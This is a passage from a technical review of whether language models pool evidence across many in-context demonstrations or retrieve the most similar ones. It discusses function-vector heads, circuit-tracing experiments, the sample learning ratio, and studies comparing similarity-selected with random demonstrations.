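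Researchers dispute whether language models trained on ordinary text do anything like this. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) reviews the arguments. Akyürek and colleagues proved in 2023 that transformers can implement both gradient descent and ridge regression for linear problems, and Dai and colleagues reported similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In 2024, Deutch and colleagues found flaws in the measures and baselines behind Dai's comparison. Shen and colleagues objected that the hand-built networks in such work have properties that real models lack. Fu and colleagues argued that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method, which reaches the answer in far fewer steps. More recently, Zhou and colleagues found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones do, as one would expect if the models learn from their errors.

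The choice between gradient descent and Newton's method matters little for this debate, because both combine evidence from every demonstration. A larger problem is that what a transformer can do on linear problems may not be what a language model does with text. Zhou's result is indirect evidence about language models themselves.

### Task vectors built from several demonstrations

Function-vector heads provide more direct evidence for the third form of the account. Researchers call the combined output of these heads a function vector or task vector. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues described such vectors in 2023 and 2024. To find the heads, Todd's group shuffled the example outputs in a prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and checked whether the correct answer became more likely. Adding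 the combined output of the most effective heads to a prompt with no demonstrations can make the model perform the task.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) examined how the demonstrations in a single prompt produce that vector. The study used six Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and prompts of three, five or ten demonstrations. Five tasks followed a clear rule, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense, and five others included ambiguous demonstrations. For instance, "let → let" fits both forming the past tense and copying the word, whereas "make → made" fits only forming the past tense.

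For each prompt, they added up the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last position, just before the answer. Then they masked attention so that this position could attend only to the query and one demonstration, and recorded the resulting vector for each demonstration. Finally, they tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum of these single-demonstration vectors. Each demonstration's weight depended on its position in the prompt and was the same for every prompt in a batch.

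In Gemma-2 2B, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the full vector (1 means the same direction) and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. When Wang and colleagues added the sum to prompts without demonstrations, it recovered most of the accuracy that the full vector gave. With five demonstrations of the capitals task, the fitted weights correspond to an N_eff of about 4.6 out of a possible 5, so in that setting the vector pools almost the whole prompt.

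But when Wang and colleagues repeated the fit with single-demonstration vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. This suggests that demonstrations of one task produce much the same vector, as expected if each describes the task and not just its own answer. A sum could therefore fit fairly well even if one demonstration dominated each prompt. The weights would not show this if the dominant demonstration's position varied, because they are shared across prompts.

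The attention patterns are therefore useful additional evidence. On the clear tasks, later demonstrations got more attention, but it was otherwise spread almost evenly. On the ambiguous tasks, more attention went to the demonstrations that settled what the task was. In ten-demonstration prompts about the past tense, the three unambiguous demonstrations got 61% of the attention that went to demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another, this fell to 32%, close to the 30% an even split would give. Letting the demonstrations attend to one another thus helped mainly by directing attention to the informative ones.

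On most ambiguous tasks, the query did not determine which demonstrations the heads attended to most. Replacing the query changed the total attention the demonstrations received, while replacing the demonstrations changed how that attention was divided among them. The query mattered more when the task was capitalising words. Wang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified transformer that must distinguish two tasks, the best solution gives less attention to ambiguous demonstrations than to unambiguous ones.

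This is the most detailed evidence that ordinary language models pool demonstrations, but it comes from short prompts. The longest prompts, used in a preliminary check on two tasks with two Gemma models, had 20 demonstrations. In that check, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, and the rebuilt vector gave 82% to 112% of the real one's accuracy. All the tasks map short inputs to short outputs, and many, like the capitals task, draw on facts the model learned in training. The results cover only the heads that form the vector, so later layers could still combine the vector with labels copied from similar demonstrations.

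### Why pooling would help even when a close match is present

A model that has estimated a rule can apply it to any query. In Lin and Lee's model, the demonstrations determine the slope, and the prediction is the slope times the query, however far the query is from the demonstrations. (Errors in the slope matter more at a distance, so unusual queries are still harder.)

Pooling could help with classification in a similar way if the model estimates the centre of each label's examples in its internal representations. If the questions under one label have a standard deviation of σ around their centre in any one direction, the average of m of them will typically differ from the centre by σ/√m in that direction. A Banking-77 prompt of 750 demonstrations has about ten per label, which gives an error of 0.32σ, and doubling the prompt's length reduces the error to 0.23σ. Adding demonstrations improves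 the estimate even if the prompt already contains a near-duplicate of the query, though each one helps less than the last.

Copying a single close match also has limited accuracy when people label similar questions differently. Suppose the bank's staff file 70% of the questions worded in a certain way under "pending card payment" and 30% under another label. A model that copies the label of one perfectly matching demonstration will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that has pooled enough of these questions to know which label is more common will be right 70% of the time. But a vote among the twenty nearest demonstrations could capture most of this benefit, so the example only counts against relying on a single demonstration.

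### What the account predicts

If a model pools evidence from the whole prompt, the demonstrations most similar to the query should have no special importance. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* proposes measuring this by dividing the model's score without the least similar 10% of demonstrations by its score without the most similar 10%. Under pooling, this ratio should be near 1. A slightly higher ratio would still be consistent with pooling, because the most similar demonstrations often share the query's label, and removing them also weakens the pooled estimate for that label. Keeping only the few most similar demonstrations should reduce accuracy much more under pooling than under retrieval.

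A language model should also outperform a nearest-neighbour classifier that has the same demonstrations, especially on queries without a close match. Its mistakes should look more like those of a method fitted to all the demonstrations, such as logistic regression.

Blocking attention between demonstrations should do little harm if the model pools evidence only at readout, as retrieval also predicts, but considerable harm if later demonstrations build on earlier ones during encoding. Sorting the demonstrations by label also distinguishes these versions. An ideal pooler would be unaffected, because Bayes' rule and ridge regression give the same result in any order, but a model that learns by contrasting neighbouring demonstrations could do worse when long stretches of the prompt carry one label.

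If models pool evidence from the whole prompt, wrong labels scattered at random should largely average out, and a wrong label on the demonstration closest to the query should matter little more than one elsewhere. When a prompt consistently swaps the usual labels, the model's prior should at first keep it using the usual ones. Once enough evidence has accumulated, the model should switch fairly quickly, including on queries with no close match. On reasoning problems, extra demonstrations should help even if no two problems share an answer, as long as the problems share a method that the model can learn from them together.

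## The view that models look up a class and pool its examples

A model could use the query to choose the relevant demonstrations, which is retrieval, and still combine many of them, which is pooling. Suppose a prompt labels sentences about animals "foo" and sentences about food "bar", and the query is about a horse. The model could recognise that the query is about an animal, attend to all the demonstrations about animals, whether or not they mention a horse, and copy the label they share.

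Cho, Kato and colleagues described an early version of this account in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six sentence-classification datasets, mostly with four demonstrations. In their account, the model first summarises each sentence at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Attention heads then copy the summary into the label token, whether or not the label is correct. After that, other heads find the label tokens whose summaries resemble the query's and copy those labels. The comparison covers only features relevant to the task, so two sentences with little else in common can match. This leaves open whether a match requires a similar sentence or only one of the same class. Gao and Gao tested this question more directly in their November 2026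 study.

### Tracing the steps inside a model

Gao and Gao used two standard methods. One is activation patching, which starts with two prompts that differ in only one part, such as a sentence. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves some of its internal vectors, then runs it on the first prompt and replaces the corresponding vectors with the saved ones. If the answer changes to the one the model gives for the second prompt, those vectors carry the information that made the answers differ.

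Head ablation removes a head's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Almost any damage to a network can affect its answers, so researchers compare the result with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

Gao and Gao measured the effects on the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The unit is the nat, and at a margin of 2 nats the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

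### What each label token stores

Keys determine where a head attends, and values what it copies. Gao and Gao changed their prompts in three ways. For the first two changes, the table also shows the effect of patching only the keys or only the values that eight upper-layer heads read at the label tokens. The model is Qwen3-4B, and the effects are in nats:

| Change to the prompt | Whole prompt | Keys only | Values only |
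|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 | – | – |

The values thus encode the label, and the keys encode the class of the sentence before it. On prompts with six demonstrations, changing the class of one sentence reduced the odds of the correct label by a factor of about 18. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length made almost no difference on average, and no patch from the prompt with that replacement changed the answer by more than 0.06 nats. Gao and Gao conclude that the class of each sentence is the only thing about it that affects the answer.

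The contrast is strong evidence that the class matters, but weaker evidence that the individual sentence doesn't. If the old and new sentences are both random members of a class, the effects of swapping them should cancel out across prompts, even in a model that gives more weight to sentences resembling the query. The 95% interval for the average effect, −0.07 to +0.23 over 168 prompts, implies that the effects on single prompts had a standard deviation of about one nat. So individual sentences do matter, perhaps because some are clearer members of their class than others. A more direct test would swap in sentences closer to the query and see whether the margin rises.

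The class effect also varies in size. In the equivalent experiments it was only −0.23 nats in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.33 in SmolLM3-3B, although on other prompts both models showed effects of 0.9 to 2.1 nats.

For each task, the middle-layer heads write a single direction into the label tokens, the same for both labels. This leaves little room for the details of a sentence, which is further evidence that the class is the important part. The models never learned certain classes from a prompt, such as those defined by word parity or by a word's third letter. When Gao and Gao added a class direction to parity prompts, at the matching label tokens and at the query, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later parts of the circuit can apparently use a class once something supplies it. This suggests that more demonstrations may not help if a model can't already represent the class, a limit on long prompts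 that the pooling account does not predict. However, the evidence for this limit is only a correlation and comes from short prompts.

### How attention divides among the matching examples

Ablating twenty of the upper-layer heads that read the labels lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Ablating any single reading head changed the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited strength of each head's output. A single head can tell the classes apart, but none directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

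For each reading head, they describe the share of attention that goes to demonstrations of the query's class as

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

where N is the number of demonstrations and n the number that match the query's class. L is the head's attention score for a matching demonstration and S its score for the attention sink, on a scale where a non-matching demonstration scores zero. R is the combined contribution of all other tokens. The formula follows from the softmax by grouping positions of the same type, so the empirical question is whether one set of constants describes a head across different prompts.

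When twelve demonstrations were divided among two, three, four or six classes, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share of attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants also predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one demonstration, with median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula's predictions failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. The median errors rose to 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula predicted too much attention for more than nine heads in ten. One Qwen head gave 18% of its attention to matching demonstrations when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Each demonstration's share therefore fell from about 3% to 2.1%, as if a roughly fixed total were divided among them. Gao and Gao could not explain why. If the additional tokens in a longer prompt were drawing attention away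 from the matching demonstrations, the sink's share should have fallen too, but it stayed between 34% and 36% in Qwen's sharpest heads.

The difference becomes large in long prompts. For a head with L = 2 and R + e^S = 20, the formula gives matching demonstrations 63% of the attention when there are six among twelve, and 88% when there are 500 among 1,000. With a fixed budget, the share would stay at 63%, and each of the 500 would get about 0.13%. The head would also copy much the same thing from 500 matching demonstrations as from six, because they all carry the same label and averaging more copies of it doesn't make it stronger. Extra members of a class would help mainly by averaging out errors, such as a wrong label or a sentence whose class the model misread. Accuracy would then level off once each class has a reasonable number of demonstrations, as it does in many-shot experiments.

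### A signal that opens the lookup, and a correction for recency

Copying a label makes sense only if the prompt contains labelled examples in the first place. Gao and Gao found that the models partly rely on whether any label has appeared twice:

1. In Qwen's early layers, sixteen heads attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token, and so mark repeats.
2. Heads in later layers average these marks over the label tokens and pass the result to the query's position.
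3. The resulting signal makes the reading heads attend less to the attention sink, which leaves more attention for the demonstrations.

When they added this signal to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score in three strong reading heads fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to matching demonstrations. Adding a random vector of the same size changed it by no more than 0.2 nats. The repeat signal may help explain why accuracy depends so heavily on repetition. The model chose the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The model could still choose a label that appeared only once if other labels repeated.

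The signal is weaker in Llama, which still produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Ablating the repeat-detecting heads changed the signal as expected in all three models, but the answers changed as predicted only in Qwen.

This signal should appear early in a many-shot prompt. If 77 labels are equally common, the chance that at least one repeats is 46% among ten random demonstrations and over 99% among thirty. The signal therefore can't explain much of the improvement from 100 demonstrations to 1,000.

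The reading heads also favour recent demonstrations, and their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. In Qwen, the 24 heads that work against the most recently seen label counteract this. Ablating them on prompts with twelve demonstrations raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but also biased the model towards the latest label. The correction is imperfect even in the intact model, where reordering the demonstrations changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, although the average stayed the same.

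Heads that work against the correct answer also appear in other models. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on rules about pairs of numbers, using four demonstrations. Setting the output of these heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task, though the models were only slightly better than chance on some of the tasks. The heads do not seem to be dedicated to correcting for recency, because one group that suppressed correct answers about numbers supported correct answers about antonyms.

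### Retrieval by class, pooling within it

If a model looks up a class and weights that class's examples equally, the effective number of examples (N_eff) depends on how many labels there are. In a prompt of 1,000 demonstrations spread evenly over 77 labels, about 13 share the query's class, so N_eff is about 13. With two labels, it is 500. The same mechanism would look like retrieval in the first prompt and pooling in the second, so researchers who tested different datasets could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

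Real heads are less selective than this. With two classes, the sharpest heads in Qwen gave matching demonstrations 60% to 80% of their attention, but a typical reading head gave a matching demonstration only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much attention as a non-matching one, a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 nats. The scores of individual demonstrations varied by about 0.5 nats. Position explains some of this variation, but similarity to the query could explain some too.

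The class account makes its own predictions for several of the tests that separate retrieval from pooling. Removing the demonstrations closest to the query should do about as much harm as removing the same number of others from the same class, and more than removing demonstrations of other classes. A wrong label on the closest match should matter no more than one on any other member of the class. If the model resembles a simple classifier, it should be one that compares the query with the average of each class rather than one that finds the nearest example. Blocking all attention between demonstrations should leave the lookup largely intact but interfere with the repeat signal, because the heads that detect repeats attend from one demonstration to another.

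The main uncertainty is whether the account applies to real many-shot prompts. Gao and Gao tested short sentences and labels that were nearly all single tokens, mostly with two classes and never more than six. Their longest prompts had eighteen demonstrations, and the attention formula had already failed at that length. They found the same components in four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger of these were better at following swapped labels. They did not test models above 8 billion parameters.

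Having many classes could also change the mechanism. One direction is enough to separate animals from food, but separating 77 kinds of banking question takes many directions, and related classes will share some of them. For example, a query about a pending card payment would partly match demonstrations about pending transfers. The more the classes overlap, the harder it is to distinguish looking up a class from searching for similar questions.

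Gao and Gao also report finding no step that resembles fitting a rule, but their tasks hardly needed one, because the models could already distinguish the classes and only had to learn which label went with each class.

### Tasks where every demonstration is relevant

Looking up a class is useful when only some of the demonstrations share the query's answer. When the task is to name capitals, no demonstration shares the query's answer, so there is no class to look up.

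Bakalova and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2 2B still attends more to demonstrations that resemble the query on such tasks. They patched the attention from the final position to the demonstrations' outputs, replacing either the keys or the vectors matched against them with those from other prompts for the same task. If similarity guided attention, the replacement should have directed it to the wrong demonstrations. But accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks, with either three or ten demonstrations. On the capitals task with ten demonstrations, it went from 80% to 81% whichever of the two was replaced.

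This is good evidence against retrieval by similarity on these tasks, but little evidence about classification, where attending to similar demonstrations would be more useful. Cho and colleagues argue that in classification, the demonstrations closest in meaning to the query have the strongest influence. Bakalova and colleagues object that this argument relies on similarities between internal representations rather than direct interventions. Both findings could be right if the model's attention depends on the task.

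A simple store of separate examples would also not explain why cutting the paths between demonstrations hurt Gemma-2 2B on some tasks. Bakalova and colleagues restricted two larger models in the same way, and with ten demonstrations accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% → 93% | 100% → 84% | 100% → 88% |
| Country to capital | 88% → 41% | 90% → 78% | 89% → 80% |
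| Capitalising words | 99% → 55% | 100% → 16% | 100% → 34% |

Larger models depend less on the missing paths when the task is naming capital cities, but not when it is capitalising words. In the capital-city task, the information that passes between demonstrations in the 2B model seems to be mainly the type of input and output, for instance that the outputs are cities.

Ambiguous demonstrations make these paths more important. Bakalova and colleagues gave the 2B model past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs have the same form in both tenses, as "put" does. The full model scored 95%, but the restricted one scored only 56%. They then took a less restricted version that scored 90% and replaced its representations of the three unambiguous verbs with ones from a prompt without any ambiguous verbs, and accuracy fell to 46%. The model had evidently encoded the informative examples differently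 because the others were ambiguous.

The function-vector heads that Wang and colleagues studied also favour unambiguous demonstrations. On past-tense prompts, this preference disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones. These keys seem to indicate how informative a demonstration is about the task, whereas the keys in Gao and Gao's prompts indicate the class of a sentence. In both cases the model selects demonstrations by something other than their overall similarity to the query.

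### Comparing heads by removing them

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, measuring accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Ablating either group lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did. However, the groups are not independent, because heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other.

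They therefore repeated the ablations while keeping the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably. In the smallest model, removing either group had about the same effect. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, so earlier studies may have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that perform both functions.

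*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on 19 tasks. Induction heads had more influence in models that gained layers during training or that reuse the same layers in a loop. Their influence also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, ablating the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, which require little besides finding earlier patterns.

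These comparisons don't directly test the class account, because neither score is designed to find heads that match by class. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures attention in repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no classes. Their function-vector score averages a head's output over many prompts for a task, which mixes queries with different answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with high induction scores worked against the class lookup by keeping the reading heads' attention on the sink. When Gao and Gao ablated the high-scoring heads, the margin rose by about a nat.

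## Whether the most similar examples are enough

Researchers have tested the retrieval account on classification prompts by keeping only the demonstrations most similar to the query, and by removing those demonstrations. The results support retrieval less than they seem to, because the "few" examples in the longest prompts number in the hundreds.

### The sample learning ratio

Zou, Khalifa and Wang, in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measure how much a task depends on close matches. They rank the demonstrations for each query by BM25, remove a tenth from one end or the other, and average over seven prompt lengths, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

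sample learning ratio = (1/7) Σ (score without the least similar 10%) / (score without the most similar 10%)

A ratio above 1 means that losing the similar demonstrations does more harm. Here is an invented case with three lengths instead of seven:

| Prompt length | Score without least similar 10% | Score without most similar 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 8,000 tokens | 60 | 48 | 1.25 |
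| 64,000 tokens | 80 | 72 | 1.11 |

The sample learning ratio would be 1.29. The shortest prompt contributes most to it, even though the gap in points is wider at 8,000 tokens, because a given gap produces a larger ratio when scores are low. A high average ratio can therefore come in large part from prompts that are not many-shot.

Across six models, Zou and colleagues found high ratios for Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC-fine, and a lower one for DialogRE, where the model names the relation between two people or things in a television dialogue. One reasoning task also had a high ratio, but it closely resembles classification because the model has to name the shape that a line of graphics code draws. These five became the "similar-sample" tasks in their benchmark. Another eleven, including mathematics and summarisation, had ratios near 1 and became the "all-sample" tasks.

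The term "all-sample" is too strong, because a model would produce a ratio near 1 whether it used all the demonstrations equally or ignored them. Zou and colleagues checked this with Llama-3.1-70B by comparing prompts lengthened with new demonstrations to prompts lengthened by repeating the same ones. Repetition did just as well on school science questions and word sorting, so these "all-sample" tasks apparently gain nothing from extra examples.

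### How much a tenth of the prompt contains

For classification, the problem is the size of the portion removed. Zou and colleagues could fit 5,386 Banking-77 demonstrations into 128,000 tokens, which implies roughly these numbers for shorter prompts if all 77 labels are equally common:

| Prompt length | Demonstrations | Closest 10% | Demonstrations per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 42 | 4 | 0.5 |
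| 8,000 tokens | 337 | 34 | 4 |
| 64,000 tokens | 2,693 | 269 | 35 |

At every prompt length, the most similar 10% contains almost eight times as many demonstrations as there are with the correct label. If BM25 ranked examples well enough, removing that 10% would remove every demonstration with the correct label, which would hurt any method of learning from the prompt. The least similar 10% will contain hardly any of these demonstrations, so removing a random 10%, which would take out about a tenth of them, would be a fairer comparison.

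The same calculation may help explain why DialogRE has a lower ratio. DialogRE has 36 relation types, so the closest 10% of demonstrations is less than four times the number for one label, compared with fifteen times for Clinic-150. But DialogRE's demonstrations are also much longer, so word overlap may be a poorer guide to the answer.

A model that pools many examples can also have a ratio above 1. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 demonstrations, and each of the closest hundred counts three times as much as each of the others. The effective number of examples (N_eff) is 800, so by that measure the model uses most of the prompt. But the closest hundred hold 25% of the total weight, and the most distant hundred hold only about 8%. If the closest hundred also include all 13 or so examples of the right label, removing that hundred leaves no examples of the label in the prompt.

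Zou and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further experiment with Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 models, they replaced the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones that had the same labels, instead of deleting them. Classification scores still fell more than scores on other tasks, whether the researchers measured similarity by BM25 or by sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). But they fell less than when the researchers deleted the demonstrations. The original effect therefore came partly from losing examples with the right label and partly from losing similar ones.

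This control is the study's best evidence for retrieval, and it counts against a strict version of the class account, in which any member of a class is as useful as any other. Its weakness is that the replacements are the most distant examples available with each label, so they will include unusual questions and, in Banking-77, some mislabelled ones. A model that estimated the centre of each class would also do worse with such examples. Replacing the closest matches with random members of the same class would be a cleaner test.

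Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B only the most similar 10% of the demonstrations in each prompt from Banking-77 and Clinic-150. Both models scored almost as well as they did with the full prompt, and the scores converged at 64,000 tokens. Removing the same 10% from the full prompt lowered the scores considerably at every length.

On Banking-77, about 2,400 of the 2,700 demonstrations add very little once the closest 270 are in the prompt. That is strong evidence against the idea that the model needs evidence from the whole prompt. But 270 is still a lot of examples. They could include all 35 examples of the right label, along with more than 200 from the labels most easily confused with it, which are the examples a model would need to learn the boundaries between labels. A model could produce this result by copying the label of the closest example, averaging over all 35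 examples of the right label, or fitting a rule to the 270. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test prompts with only the closest one, five or 35 examples.

The test also shows only which demonstrations are sufficient, so the model may use others when it has them all. It might combine evidence from all 2,700 demonstrations but do equally well with 270, because the discarded ones mostly have labels irrelevant to the query.

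### Selected and random demonstrations

Another way to test the importance of similar examples is to choose them for each query from a large training set and compare the results with random selection. BM25's large but shrinking advantage on Banking-77 is the clearest case, but Bertsch and colleagues found some advantage on all five of their classification datasets. The table gives the best accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 at any number of demonstrations:

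| Dataset | Random selection | BM25 selection |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| TREC-fine | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| NLU | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Banking-77 | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Clinic-150 | 89.3% | 93.8% |

The gap between BM25 and random selection would narrow in long prompts even if the model used examples the same way at every length. BM25 eventually runs out of examples that share any informative word with the query, and Bertsch and colleagues filled the remaining places at random. By then, random selection also does so well that BM25 has little room to improve on it. Pooling evidence from all the examples can explain the narrowing as easily as relying on the most similar ones, since a long random prompt contains close matches as well as plenty of evidence about every label.

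A small number of selected demonstrations can provide most of the benefit. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 demonstrations. On TREC-fine, accuracy with similar demonstrations hardly changed after the first 50, while accuracy with random ones was still rising at 200. Prompts with 20 similar demonstrations and the rest random did as well as prompts with only similar ones. Twenty is a tighter limit than Zou's 270, but TREC-fine has about 109 training examples per label, so all 20 could still share the query's label.

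The results on MetaTool, where the model chooses the software tool for each request, are harder to explain as retrieval of similar examples. Similar demonstrations were barely better than no demonstrations, but random ones helped, and a mixture of the two helped more. Examples unlike the query were evidently useful, perhaps because they showed the range of tools.

Golchin and colleagues also tested three reasoning tasks with only 100 labelled examples available. They compared a prompt containing all 100 with prompts of the same length that repeated some of the examples closest to the query and left out some of the others. The best of these mixtures raised performance by about 3% to 6%, though choosing the best of several will have inflated the gain somewhat. The closest examples were in the full prompt too, so a model that reliably found and relied on them should have gained little from seeing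 them twice. The models seem to have given the less similar examples more weight than was useful.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the most similar demonstrations with the least similar, using up to 128 of either. Averaged over five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the most similar sets consistently performed better on Banking-77, though not on reasoning tasks. The Banking-77 result was almost inevitable, since any account in which labels matter predicts it. The training set has about 130 examples per label, so the 128 most similar could nearly all share the query's label, while the 128 least similar would include almost none that do.

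*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on the other side. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. With 64 demonstrations, choosing the examples most similar to the query was significantly better than choosing at random in only 5 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. At a 5% significance threshold, two or three of those could be due to chance.

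For classification, the rate was higher, at 3 of 15. Selecting for variety did better, with 6 of 15. To explain the small differences, Baek and colleagues measure how much of a sentence-embedding space the demonstrations span. In almost all the datasets, 64 examples span more than 80% of the volume that the full dataset spans, whichever method selects them.

However, that measure describes how far the examples spread, not how close they are to a given query. A few unusual examples around the edge could enclose nearly the whole dataset and still leave most queries without a similar example. On a task with 77 equally common labels, 64 random demonstrations would contain no example of the right label for 43% of queries, so the choice of examples should matter a great deal. It did matter on TREC-fine, where the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had even more demonstrations.

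The datasets may explain the disagreement. Baek and colleagues chose classification tasks with long inputs, and average accuracy was only about 54%. If two long texts can be similar and still have different labels, selecting examples by similarity will not help much, even if the model works by retrieving similar examples from its prompt.

A small difference in performance between selected and random demonstrations does little to settle the dispute, because a model that relies on the most similar examples may use a different measure of similarity from the researchers'. A large difference also does little to settle it unless both prompts contain the same number of examples with the correct label.

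### Small sets that help with every query

Some demonstrations are more useful than others without being similar to the query. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, asked whether the gains from long prompts come from the number of examples or from a few especially good ones. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro on three reasoning tasks, where each demonstration included a solution that the model itself had written. Their method had three steps:

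1. They ran the model with many random subsets of the demonstrations and recorded its accuracy on a set of test questions.
2. They fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from which demonstrations are in the prompt.
3. They ranked each demonstration by how much its presence raises the predicted accuracy, then built new prompts from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

On a task about what a pronoun refers to, fewer than 20 of the top demonstrations worked almost as well as all 42. On the shape-naming task, the top ten worked at least as well as the bottom thirty. On two of the three tasks, accuracy peaked early and then fell as lower-ranked demonstrations were added to the prompt.

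These findings offer another explanation for the accuracy curve. A longer random prompt is more likely to include the influential examples, so accuracy can rise even if the other examples contribute nothing. This resembles the retrieval account, but Wan and colleagues measured influence over all the test questions together. The same small set helped across the whole task, so those examples can't all have been close matches for each question. If anything, this suggests that they taught the model something general about the task.

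These demonstrations may also be useful because their worked solutions are better. When the researchers put the best demonstrations in the prompt and had the model rewrite the solutions to the others, the new versions outperformed the originals at every prompt length. Banking questions have no worked solutions, so it is unclear whether some of them also make better demonstrations than the rest. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, a 2025 study, offers some evidence that the pattern is broader. It reports that one fixed set of demonstrations, chosen for each task, gave better results than random selection on nine datasets from five kinds of task.

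The most similar examples are not always the most useful outside language tasks either. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) studies a model that controls a simulated robot. Across 19 tasks, demonstrations chosen for their measured effect on success outperformed those chosen for visual similarity by about 11 percentage points.

### Similar examples and task recognition

Whether a model needs a similar example may depend on whether it already knows the task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, separated example similarity from knowledge of the task in eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters. To provide the closest possible match, they put the query itself, with a label, among six demonstrations.

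To judge whether a model recognised the task, they examined its internal vectors at the demonstrations' labels. They converted the vector at each layer into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary, and looked for a word that names the task, such as "capital" when the examples pair countries with their capitals. The score is one divided by the best rank the word reaches at any layer, so it is 1 if the word comes first and 0.1 if it never gets above tenth. By this measure, the models recognised sentiment classification and the naming of capitals, but not TREC's classification of questions. Their behaviour differed accordingly:

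| | Similar example present | No similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | Model uses its existing knowledge and can also draw on the similar example's label | Model uses its existing knowledge, and extra demonstrations help little |
| Task not recognised | Model copies the similar example's label | Model fails, often repeating the first demonstration's label |

This could explain why long prompts are so useful for tasks with many narrow labels. If a model can't recognise such a task, it depends on finding a similar example, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain one. Zhao and colleagues also draw this conclusion.

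Their experiments don't show that it holds for long prompts. An exact copy of the query among six demonstrations is much easier to find than a loose paraphrase among a thousand, so a model that copies from the exact match might combine information from many demonstrations in the longer prompt. The recognition score is also doubtful for a task such as TREC, which has no obvious one-word name. A model might recognize the task without ranking the researchers' chosen word highly.

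### When more demonstrations lower accuracy

An ideal retriever would ignore irrelevant demonstrations, and an ideal pooler would give them little weight, so on neither account should a longer prompt do harm. In practice it sometimes does. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on QNLI, where the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
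|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |

QNLI has only two labels, so guessing would score about 50%. The score of 20.3% without demonstrations therefore suggests that many answers were in the wrong form, which the exact-match scoring counted as errors. Some of the later decline could have the same cause. The decline also didn't occur on every task, since the same model continued to improve slightly up to 1,024 demonstrations when judging whether sentences were grammatical.

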